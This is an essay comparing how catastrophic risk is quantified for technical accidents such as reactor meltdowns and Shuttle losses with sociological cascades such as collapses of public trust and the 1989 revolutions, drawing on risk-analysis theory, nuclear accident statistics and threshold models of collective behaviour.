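# Why sociological cascades are harder to quantify than technical accidents as catastrophic risks

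## What it takes to put a number on a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk analysis is the attempt to estimate how likely a disaster is and how much harm it would do. Many of its methods come from engineering, and they work best on discrete technical accidents, which are failures of engineered systems with an identifiable start, place and set of consequences, such as a dam burst or a reactor meltdown. Analysts have had less success with disasters that develop through people's beliefs and institutions. A sociological cascade is a change of belief or conduct that spreads through a population because each person who changes makes others more likely to change. Cascades range in size from bank runs to revolutions. Institutional decay is the gradual loss of an institution's ability to do its job or to restrain those in power. Both can produce diffuse societal harm, which is spread over many people and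 years and isn't marked by any single event.

Estimating the probability of a core meltdown at a nuclear power station next year is hard, but everyone who tries is estimating the same thing. A core meltdown means that the fuel in a reactor overheats and melts, and inspectors can eventually look inside and see whether it did. The probability of a collapse of public trust in government can't be estimated until someone defines what would count as a collapse.

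The United States has an unusually long record of public trust in government. Since 1958 pollsters have asked Americans whether they trust the government in Washington to do what is right at least most of the time. Bell (2025) collected the results in *Public Trust in Government* for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The share who said they did was 77% in 1964 and 17% in September 2025. Whether and when trust collapsed depends on how collapse is defined. If it means falling below half the peak, trust had collapsed by December 1974, when the figure was 36%. If it means a single poll below 20%, the collapse came in January 1994, and if the threshold is 15%, it came in October 2011. If it means two consecutive polls below 15%, trust had not collapsed by September 2025.

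Newer polls do not resolve the matter. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026), from the polling company Gallup, reported record lows in October 2026 for Americans' trust in the government to handle domestic and international problems, and for their trust in each of its three branches. Three months earlier, Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) had found average trust in national institutions below 30% for the fifth year running. A record low might be counted as an event, but it is not obvious how to count a condition that has lasted five years.

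### From three questions to one number

Analysts have had trouble even defining "risk." The Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to do so in its early days. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the committee worked for four years, gave up, and advised each author to pick a definition and explain it.

The definition that textbooks still teach comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. On their account, anyone who asks about a risk is asking three things: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage it does. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

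R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

No list of scenarios is ever complete, so Kaplan and Garrick added a row for everything nobody has thought of, which also gets a probability. The evidence for that probability is that no such scenario has occurred in all the years of experience so far. This is good evidence when many similar plants have run for decades, but weaker evidence for a society whose media and political parties have changed radically in that time.

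To compare risks, analysts often reduce each one to its expected harm, which they calculate by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its harm and adding the results.

Expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Here is a chemical plant, with invented numbers:

| Outcome | Probability in a year | Deaths | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 0.989 | 0 | 0 |
| Small leak | 0.010 | 2 | 0.02 |
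| Large leak | 0.001 | 500 | 0.50 |

The total is 0.52 deaths a year. It is a yearly figure because engineers generally state probability per unit of time. When they put a price on the damage, the result is in euros per year, as TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* explains.

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence. They wanted decision-makers to see the whole curve, which shows, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much. Expected harm is only the mean of the distribution that the curve describes. A second plant that kills one worker in 52 years out of every hundred has the same expected harm as the plant in the table, but few people would consider the two equally acceptable to live near. The large leak supplies 96% of the expected harm in the table, so the total depends almost entirely on the row the analyst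 is likely to know least about. If the true probability of a large leak is three in a thousand, expected harm rises from 0.52 to 1.52. Heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average, make this problem worse.

### Five requirements

To fill in one row of such a table, an analyst needs a countable event, a base rate or causal model that gives its probability, and a bounded magnitude. To act on the row, she also needs to be able to attribute the event to a cause. To have any reason to believe it, she needs to be able to check later whether the forecast was right. These requirements apply to any risk, whether it is a technical accident or a sociological cascade.

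A probability has to refer to a countable event. Forecasters define that event with a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance that decides whether it has happened. "Trust in government will collapse" has no such rule. "National polling this month will put trust below 15%" is still ambiguous, because polls taken in the same month can disagree. Bell's table includes two polls from October 2011, a Pew poll early in the month that put trust at 20% and a CBS/New York Times poll about two weeks later that put it at 10%. A forecaster who had not named the pollster could have claimed either result. It also matters whose trust is measured. Between May 2024 and September 2025, as the presidency changed hands, overall trust fell only from 22% to 17%, while trust among Democrats fell from 35% to 9% and trust among Republicans rose from 11% to 26%.

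A precise criterion can also settle a forecast without showing whether a catastrophe happened. CNN recorded 14% in July 2014, but few people remember that summer as catastrophic.

The choice of event can change the probability by orders of magnitude. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives the example of a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. The forecast may mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past, or that rain will fall for about 40% of this particular day, in which case rain at some point is close to certain. The same ambiguity affects AI systems, which the European Union's AI Act regulates according to their risk. The chance that one conversation with a system harms somebody may be tiny, while the chance that at least one conversation does so during the year is high. If, hypothetically, the first chance is one in a million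 and people hold ten million independent conversations, the second is above 99.99%. A company that wants light regulation can choose the lower probability, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking".

Engineers also have the advantage of starting from a design. Kaplan advised analysts to begin by writing down the "as-planned" scenario, so that every accident is a departure from it. Public trust has no such plan to measure departures from. The 77% level in 1964 may have been a healthy norm from which the country fell, or it may have reflected an unusual deference that no democracy should expect to last.

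The analyst then has to estimate the event's probability. One way is to start from a base rate, which is how often such an event has happened in a defined set of comparable cases, called the reference class. Kaplan and Garrick use the example of a turbine trip, an unplanned shutdown of a power station's turbine. An analyst counts the trips at this plant and at similar plants, then combines both counts with general engineering knowledge through Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability using evidence. Six trips in twenty years would give the plant a base rate of 0.3 a year. Similarity can be hard to judge, but turbines of the same make do resemble each other. For a collapse of trust, the reference class could be every democracy since 1945, only the rich ones, or the United States alone, and the United States has had no cases, one or several, depending on how collapse is defined.

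The alternative is a causal model, in which the analyst breaks the event into steps, estimates a probability for each and combines them. Engineers use this method for accidents too rare to count. It works if the steps work the same way each time. Valves mostly do, but people can change their behavior in response to each other and to the forecasts.

Kaplan and Garrick thought an analyst could state a probability with neither a base rate nor a good model. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, which they explained by comparison with a lottery. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. In this sense even a one-off event has a probability, and a shortage of data is the reason to use one. *On how to conceptualise and describe risk*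 cites Stirling's 2007 objection that risk assessment without strong knowledge of probabilities and outcomes is irrational, unscientific and potentially misleading. Kaplan and Garrick are surely right that a careful person can always produce a number. But a degree of belief looks the same in print as a measured frequency, and readers can tell them apart only by asking where the number came from and how the forecaster's earlier numbers turned out.

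The size of the harm, x, also needs an upper limit. Without one, the product can be arbitrarily large even when p is minute. A reactor holds a finite amount of radioactive material, and a finite number of people live downwind. It is much less clear where the damage from lost trust would stop, or what unit to measure it in. Gasiola and colleagues note that courts price some violations of rights (€400 in one case, for an unlawful transfer of a person's data abroad). Yet the European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act held that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money, and effects on democracy or the rule of law are no easier to quantify. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity when they can't be priced. A ranking can help a regulator decide what to look at first, but it can't go into the expected-harm sum by itself, because the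 sum depends on how much worse one harm is than another.

Attribution means working out how much of a harm would not have happened without a given cause. A forecast can be made without it, but a decision usually requires it, because someone considering paying for a remedy has to know how much harm the remedy would remove. After an explosion, investigators can often identify the part that failed. Bell discusses the long fall in American trust alongside the Vietnam War, the Watergate scandal and a worsening economy, which overlap so closely that polls alone cannot show how much of the decline each one caused. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 papers on large-scale risks to society from AI and concluded that such risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up rather than strike suddenly. The review recorded how scholars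 describe the risks without judging whether the descriptions are plausible, so its finding is more about the literature than about the risks themselves.

Finally, someone must be able to check how good the forecast was. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The Brier score measures accuracy by averaging the squared difference between each stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

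Both measures need many resolved forecasts, and rare catastrophes of every kind, including meltdowns, provide few. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand per year and another puts it at one in ten thousand. Fifty years without a disaster have a 95% chance of occurring if the first analyst is right and a 99.5% chance if the second is, so seeing them pass would hardly show which analyst is right. Engineers can at least check their estimates for parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough to count. Forecasts of opinion polls can also be checked often, but skill at predicting next year's poll doesn't prove skill at predicting a collapse.

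### Fast cascades and slow decay

A revolution and a weakening court defeat the analyst at different points. (The UK government draws a similar line when it sorts its risks into acute and chronic ones.)

It is easy to define what counts as a revolution, such as the government being driven from the capital, but hard to estimate the probability of one. Each person's decision to join depends on what others do, so a protest that fizzles and a protest that topples the state may look alike on the first evening. No single country has revolutions often enough to give a useful base rate. The size of the harm is also uncertain, because a change of regime may cost a handful of lives or start a civil war, and many of the people who live through it may regard it as a gain.

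The court presents nearly the reverse problem. Suppose a government lowers the judges' retirement age, fills the vacancies with allies, trims the court's budget and, some years later, ignores a ruling. Observers can follow every step, and they will usually be right if they forecast that the court will change little in the next year. But there is no particular day when it stopped functioning as a court, so there is no event to count. The harm comes later and elsewhere, when officials rig a contract or jail a journalist and no judge stops them. The analyst then has to work out which of those wrongs an independent court would have prevented.

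American trust in government has changed both slowly and quickly. It took ten years to fall from 77% to 36%. But in 2001 the CBS/New York Times figure rose from 31% in January to 55% in late October, after the September 11 attacks, and by July 2007 it had fallen to 24%. A trend line drawn in the spring of 2001 would have been badly wrong by that autumn, but might have seemed right six years later.

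Slow decay can also lead to a fast cascade. A court that has lost its independence may be unable to settle a disputed election, and the dispute can bring crowds into the streets. Kaplan and Garrick wanted scenario categories that do not overlap, so that no event appears in two rows of the table. If the court decays for fifteen years and people then die in an uprising, it is hard to say which row the deaths belong in.

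## Reactor accidents: how the probability of a technical failure is calculated

Engineers call their causal model of a reactor a probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. It covers how often each part of the plant fails and which combinations of failures would melt the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps such a model for every commercial reactor in the country. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, critics complained that these models gave figures far below the world's actual accident rate. NRC staff members answered this criticism in a long guide to the method, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016).

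### From a power cut to a death toll

An assessment begins with a list of initiating events, which are disturbances such as a broken pipe, a fire or the loss of power from the grid. For each one, the analyst draws an event tree. The tree branches at every safety system the plant would then need, with one branch for the system working and one for it failing. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends with either a safe reactor or a damaged core. The analyst adds up the frequencies of the sequences that end with a damaged core. This total is the plant's core damage frequency, as the NRC explains.

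A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because the fuel keeps giving off heat, and the cooling pumps need electricity. To illustrate one accident sequence with invented numbers, suppose the plant loses outside power once every ten years on average. Both of its backup diesel generators fail in one of every hundred such outages, and in one of every ten of those cases, the staff fail to restore power in time.

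Core damage frequency = 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year, or 1 in 10,000

The reactor sits inside the containment, a heavy structure meant to hold radioactive material in. If the containment fails in one out of ten core damage accidents, a large release happens with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. If such a release would eventually kill 1,000 people, the expected harm from this sequence is 0.01 deaths a year, the same unit a later section uses to compare accidents with cascades. A real assessment adds up thousands of sequences.

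Many assessments, which the NRC calls Level 1, stop at core damage. Level 2 studies also estimate the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 studies also estimate illness and land contamination. The later levels matter because core damage accidents can release very different amounts. The accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 each count as one core damage accident, but in figures that Siu and colleagues tabulate, the first released about 0.55 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine and the second about 1.2 million.

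The 0.01 for the generators comes from a second diagram, the fault tree, which starts from the failure of a system and works back to the component failures that could produce it. Suppose a generator refuses to start 6% of the time, overheats 3% of the time and is out for repair 1% of the time. Any of these makes it unavailable, so the analyst adds them and gets roughly 0.1. The plant loses all backup power only if both generators fail, so she multiplies 0.1 by 0.1 to get 0.01.

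The failure rates at the bottom of the tree are the best supported numbers in the calculation. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates used in assessments generally agree with operating records. NRC researchers also compared estimates one level up, for five types of safety system, with operating experience. Four matched reasonably well, and the researchers had too little data to judge the fifth.

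### One cause, many failures

The multiplication rests on a rule of probability that always holds:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Analysts can go wrong by overlooking the condition "given A." They need the generators' failure rate on days when the grid is down, which may be higher than the everyday rate. For example, a hurricane that brings down the power lines may also flood the generator room. Analysts can use the everyday rate only if the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the others more likely.

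Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause disables several components at once. Suppose that in one power cut out of fifty, a flood or a batch of bad fuel disables both generators. The chance of losing all backup power is then 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.01), or about 0.03, and the sequence is three times as frequent as before. A common cause also makes adding a third generator less effective. The third generator would cut the risk tenfold, to 0.001, if failures were independent, but only from 0.030 to 0.021 if the common cause disables all three.

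In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) gives two examples of how treating failures as independent can make an accident seem too unlikely. In 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophe at one of its reactors at one in a million a year, reasoning that three subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing together would be about one in a hundred billion.

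Modern assessments assign separate probabilities to common causes of failure, so no competent analyst would treat 13 generators on one shoreline as independent. But analysts can include only the causes they think of, and they know much less about how often very large tsunamis occur than about how often pumps fail.

### The Reactor Safety Study and what followed

Before the 1970s, estimates of the chance of a reactor accident varied wildly, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Stephen Hanauer, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, found the case for a full probabilistic study persuasive but worrying. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wondered. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the work that became the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), commonly known as WASH-1400. It estimated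 the frequency of core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

Before the study, designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Rasmussen's team found that smaller breaks could contribute more to the risk because they were more likely. The team also drew engineers' attention to human error and common-cause failure.

The study's overall risk figures were less well received. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported three years later (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). According to an NRC summary, the group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but thought its error bounds far too narrow. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his group had commended the method, but the NRC announced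 that it did not regard the overall risk figures as reliable.

The industry replied through a contractor, Science Applications, Inc., whose *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the average in WASH-1400 was most likely 12 times too high. It also estimated that the error bars were 13 times too small, so the study's defenders agreed with its reviewers that it understated the uncertainty.

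In March 1979 a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and coolant drained away while the operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had said that this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, deserved more attention, but they had not foreseen all of it. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, mainly blame the control room's poor diagnostic equipment, which WASH-1400 had left out of the relevant probability. They add that the errors at Chernobyl seven years later, where operators took harmful actions of their own, lay outside the scope of any risk analysis of the time.

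The NRC followed WASH-1400 with NUREG-1150, a study of five plants published in draft in 1989 and in final form in 1990. It gave ranges as well as single figures, and for most of the plants the top of the range was about ten times the bottom or more. NUREG-1150 and several industry studies also identified the risk of "station blackout", in which a plant loses grid and backup power together, as happened at Fukushima two decades later. Benjamin and colleagues therefore class Fukushima as a known risk, though they concede that others would say engineers had underestimated it. Both descriptions seem right, because engineers knew what a blackout would do to a reactor but had badly misjudged how likely one was at that site.

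### Three meltdowns or eleven

Siu and colleagues collected recent core damage frequencies for 61 American reactors, including contributions from fires, floods and earthquakes. The frequencies ranged from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 a year, with an average near 1 in 20,000. For new designs, they ranged from about 4 in 100 million to 2 in a million a year.

The obvious check is to divide the number of accidents by the world's reactor-years. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives one such count, and Siu and colleagues report another by Thomas Cochran. The resulting rates differ by a factor of nearly four.

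| What counts as an accident | Accidents | Reactor-years | Reactor-years per accident | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima (as one) | 3 | 15,000 | 5,000 | Benjamin and colleagues |
| Significant melting at a commercial reactor, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 2,541 | Raju |
| The same, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1,906 | Raju |
| Any core damage, Fukushima as one | 10 | over 19,000 | about 1,900 | Visualizing Energy |
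| Accidents at any reactor ever connected to a grid, Fukushima as three | 11 | 14,400 | about 1,300 | Cochran, in Siu and colleagues |

The fourth row runs to the end of 2021. The world's reactors add a little over 400 reactor-years annually, so the total by late 2026 should be near 21,000. If no core has been damaged since then, ten accidents would make the rate about one per 2,100 reactor-years.

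All of these rates are well above 1 in 20,000, but how strongly they count against the engineers' model depends on the row. If the true rate everywhere were 1 in 20,000, then 15,000 reactor-years would produce three or more accidents about 4% of the time. The chance of six or more would be roughly 1 in 7,000, and the chance of eight or more would be below 1 in 500,000. That last calculation treats the eight accidents as independent, although a single tsunami caused three of them. Raju is right that all three belong in a rate per reactor, but they are not three separate pieces of evidence against the model.

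Raju mainly disputed the figures that manufacturers gave for new reactors, some as low as 1 in 10 million. On assumptions he considered favourable to the industry, he estimated a probability of about 4 in a trillion trillion that the true rate is that low. To address the objection that the accidents happened at older reactors of other designs, he let safety improve exponentially over time and vary between regions, and he still could not reconcile the record with the claims. This accounts for steady improvement, but a design that removes the old causes of accidents altogether is harder to judge from the old accidents.

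Siu and colleagues make the same objection to all the worldwide counts. Dividing accidents by reactor-years treats the plants as identical machines running under identical conditions, but reactors differ and change over time. This is the reference class problem, and narrowing the class doesn't solve it. The United States had one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. From that, Siu and colleagues derive a 90% range for the American rate of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,250, which includes both the engineers' average and every rate in the table.

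Statisticians also disagree about whether experience has made reactors safer. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no learning from past accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of accidents, so they used lists from the Guardian newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, and the answer depended on which list they used. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) instead ranked accidents by cost in dollars. Scientists for Global Responsibility's summary of that line of work, *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, reports that accidents became much less frequent after Chernobyl and that the rate has stayed roughly constant since. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) concluded that engineers' standard analyses understate the frequency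 of nuclear events costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about a hundred.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew its Space Shuttles 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two of them with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. That is one loss in about 68 flights.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that working engineers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, as he pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA lost two in 135 flights. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights was about one in a million at the managers' rate and about 39% at the engineers' rate.

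The managers' figure did not come from PRA. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes how NASA resisted the method and quotes its former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

NASA later used PRA to estimate what the risk had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the agency's then-current model, which incorporated thirty years of lessons, to the Shuttle as it stood at earlier dates. Benjamin and colleagues report the resulting estimate for the first flight as 1 in 12, while a news report reposted by collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen. By either account, even the engineers had been far too optimistic. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, then dropped in steps, mostly after accidents had exposed its causes. The estimated risk also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped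 using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank, because more debris then struck the orbiter.

These retrospective figures are model estimates, not measurements. The shuttle's record through the Challenger accident was one loss in 25 flights, which would be unremarkable whether the risk of loss per flight was 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

Benjamin and colleagues used the Shuttle results to estimate the risk from scenarios nobody has thought of, for which Kaplan and Garrick reserved a row that analysts usually leave blank. They removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents and compared the risk estimates. Just before Challenger, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. They estimated the same ratio at between 4 and 10 for WASH-1400. It was about 10 for early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets and about 1 for the American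 Delta, whose designers had already replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket. Total risk across the launch programmes typically halved after about 40 flights because engineers fixed each new fault as it appeared.

### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought the missing scenarios were a permanent feature of some technologies. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after he studied Three Mile Island, he focused on two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack for anyone to intervene. Perrow argued that when a system has both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a disaster, and that extra safety devices may not help because they add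 interactions of their own. The idea remains influential, and *Affirmative safety* (2024) cites it in a proposal to adapt industrial risk management to AI.

Perrow used "normal" to mean built into the system, so a normal accident can still be very rare. His argument gives good reason to expect that any list of accident sequences is incomplete, but it provides no way to tell whether the missing sequences add 10% to the total probability of an accident or multiply it by ten.

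In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), the sociologist John Downer described recurring arguments that experts use to defend their figures after an accident: the assessment had not really failed, it had failed but other plants were different, people had broken the rules, or engineers had since fixed the problem. Siu and colleagues make some of these arguments in their guide. They write that an accident the model rated unlikely does not necessarily prove the model wrong, that foreign reactors are not comparable with American ones, and that plants have improved since earlier accidents. Each point is reasonable, but if analysts accept all three after every accident, hardly any accident could count against the published number. Downer contrasts reactors with airliners, because engineers can confirm an airliner's reliability from an enormous number of flights in similar aircraft.

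The engineers' best reply is that a PRA is meant mainly for finding weak points and comparing remedies, rather than for calculating the total. Siu and colleagues say that it helps the NRC do both, and that it does not predict the future. A regulator deciding on a change to a plant can run the model with and without the change, and many of the errors will be the same in both runs and largely cancel. If the analyst in the example above has underestimated the frequency of power cuts by a factor of five, her core damage frequency will be too low by the same factor, but she will still get the proportion by which a third generator reduces it right.

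This reply works for errors that affect both options equally, but a missing common cause affects them unequally. An analyst who overlooked the flood would report that the third generator cuts the risk tenfold, when it actually cuts it by less than a third, and might recommend the generator over a sea wall. The rankings are more trustworthy than the totals only if the list of causes is fairly complete. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), one of whom worked at a Swiss nuclear plant, also judge the method weakest when it is used to estimate the overall level of risk. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, they recommend combining it with statistics on precursors, the near misses that might have become meltdowns.

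Technical accidents are easy to quantify only in comparison with sociological cascades. Engineers know the failure rates of components well, and most estimates of how often today's reactors melt down fall within a factor of ten or fifteen of each other. They know less about how often large early releases happen, and these do most of the harm. Siu and colleagues count Chernobyl as the only one in about 15,200 reactor-years and calculate a 90% range from 3 in a million to 2 in 10,000 a year, so the top of the range is nearly seventy times the bottom. Even so, the people who dispute these figures agree on what a reactor-year is and roughly how many have passed, and they can name every accident they disagree about counting.

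## The revolutions of 1989: hidden opinions and sudden change

At the start of 1989, communist parties governed Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania, as they had for about forty years. By the end of December, each had lost its leader, its monopoly of power or both. Historians can date these revolutions to within a few weeks. Hardly anyone predicted them, and the economist Timur Kuran has argued that this was not due to chance.

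The change was most complete in East Germany. The regime there had crushed a rebellion by half a million people in June 1953, and mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years, as the political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1997) recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* On 25 September 1989 citizens of Leipzig began marching every Monday. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and on 3 October 1990 the country ceased to exist. The historian Timothy Garton Ash quipped that the revolution had taken ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary and ten weeks in East Germany, and might take ten days in Czechoslovakia.

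### Who expected it

The Czechoslovak authorities arrested the playwright Václav Havel on 27 October 1989. A month later a musician told him he would probably be a candidate for president, and Havel took it for a joke. Parliament elected him unanimously on 29 December. He told the story to the US Congress in a speech that the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It! reprints in *The Soviet Union's flag came down for the last time today 1991*.

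Professional observers did little better. In RRCHNM's *Scholar Interviews*, the historian Gale Stokes recalls how sceptical Western officials were that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev would bring real change. The West German public may have had some inkling of change. *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, from German History in Documents and Images, shows that the share expecting a united Germany in the foreseeable future rose from 7% in 1983 to 23% in 1989. But most of that 23% said only "probably", and another 44% were unsure.

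*Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) reports a poll from early 1990 in which the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. About three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise, and one in twenty said they had expected it. People usually exaggerate what they knew beforehand, so these answers are fairly good evidence of surprise. The wording of the question weakens that evidence, though, because someone who had expected a bloody revolution would also have had to say no.

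### One missing rioter

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) had explained how such surprises could happen. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before she joins in. Suppose 100 people are in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, two people are now rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

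If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter breaks his window, nobody is willing to be the second, and the riot ends. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, so any survey would show the two crowds as the same, even though the original crowd produces a hundred rioters and the new one produces one.

Less contrived crowds, in which the outcome doesn't depend on one person, can behave in the same way. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve. Suppose the average threshold in a very large crowd is 25%, and a few people would riot alone. If the standard deviation is 12.2 percentage points, the riot stops growing at 5% or 6% of the crowd. If it is 12.3, almost everyone riots. Even if a pollster got 1,000 people to report their thresholds exactly, her estimate of the standard deviation would have a standard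 error of nearly 0.3 points, so she could not tell which of the two crowds she was polling.

### What people concealed

In Kuran (1989), *Sparks and prairie fires*, which came out in April of that year, thresholds depend on what people want and what they dare to say. Each citizen has a private preference, which is the position she would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which is the one she lets others see. Kuran calls it preference falsification when social or political pressure makes the two differ. The citizen chooses her public position, y, to get the most from this sum:

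V = R(y) + N(y, given x)

R is the reward or punishment for publicly taking position y, and it depends on how many others are on that side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as y moves away from her private preference, x. The formula leaves out how much she would value a new government, because one person can hardly affect whether there is one. As the opposition grows, she faces less punishment for siding with it. Her threshold is the size of the opposition at which the satisfaction of being honest outweighs the punishment, so the people who most dislike the regime tend to have the lowest thresholds.

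Kuran describes several imaginary societies. In two of them nobody dissents, so a visitor would see loyal crowds in both. In the first, if a rumour of mass opposition spread, everyone would soon drift back to the government. In the second, everyone would switch to the opposition if people came to believe that over 20% of the country backed it. Kuran defines a society's "revolutionary potential" as the size of the possible switch minus the push needed to start it, so the first society scores 0 and the second scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

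The residents would be no better informed than the visitor, since each of them knows only her own mind and perhaps her family's. Communist governments helped keep people from learning each other's views. Czechoslovakia conducted opinion polls, but according to a source cited in *Now out of Never*, every issue of the official polling bulletin carried a reminder to researchers that it was "not even for your friends and acquaintances".

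Measuring discontent alone would not solve the problem. In another of Kuran's hypothetical societies, a fifth of the people privately agree with the opposition completely, but nobody speaks out because nobody else does. He cites a study by David Snyder and Charles Tilly that found no correlation between hardship and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. He gives more weight to a regime's willingness to repress, which had weakened in France before 1789 and in Iran before 1979. That willingness is at least partly visible. Gorbachev's reforms were visible too, but observers disagreed about how far he would let them go.

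### Remembering a revolution

Kuran also tried to explain why a revolution that surprised everybody soon looks inevitable. Iran is his best example. In September 1977 a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. In December 1978, a month before the Shah fled, aides to the exiled cleric Ayatollah Khomeini were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Writers now attribute the revolution to hatred of the Shah, his secret police and his government's corruption. That hatred already existed in 1977, but the people who felt it had kept quiet.

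After a revolution, people can safely talk about old grievances and have reason to exaggerate them. Those who changed sides in the final week may say they had lost faith years before. Historians then find plenty of testimony for whatever theory they favour. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in experiments in the 1970s that even people with nothing to gain overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it.

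This affects survey data as well as memoirs. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 people in Leipzig at the end of 1990 and found that many thought their own participation had made a difference. They took this as evidence that protesters had overestimated their influence, which would help explain why they took the risk. Lohmann replied that the respondents already knew they had won. They might have answered differently after a defeat. Opp answered that surveys still reveal more about the protesters' attitudes than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions and no data. He has a point, but hindsight may still have biased the survey answers. Polls taken before a revolution understate discontent and polls taken afterwards may overstate it, which makes it hard to learn what a country looks like just before a revolution.

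### Mondays in Leipzig

Attendance at the Leipzig marches is better evidence than memory, because people took a risk by taking part. A small congregation had prayed for peace at St Nicholas' Church on Mondays since the early 1980s, and about 1,200 people gathered there on 4 September 1989, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays! Badge*. By then tens of thousands of East Germans were leaving for the West through neighbouring countries. The Runde Ecke Leipzig museum's *October 2, 1989* reports that this exodus prompted more of those who stayed to protest openly.

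The decisive Monday was 9 October. *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig* (Schneider, 1990), a retrospective account, describes how the police and local party officials prepared for violence and then chose restraint in front of 70,000 demonstrators.

| Monday in 1989 | People | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | about 1,200 | Deutschlandmuseum |
| 2 October | up to 20,000 | Runde Ecke Leipzig |
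| 9 October | about 70,000 | Schneider |
| 6 November | over 300,000 | Lohmann |

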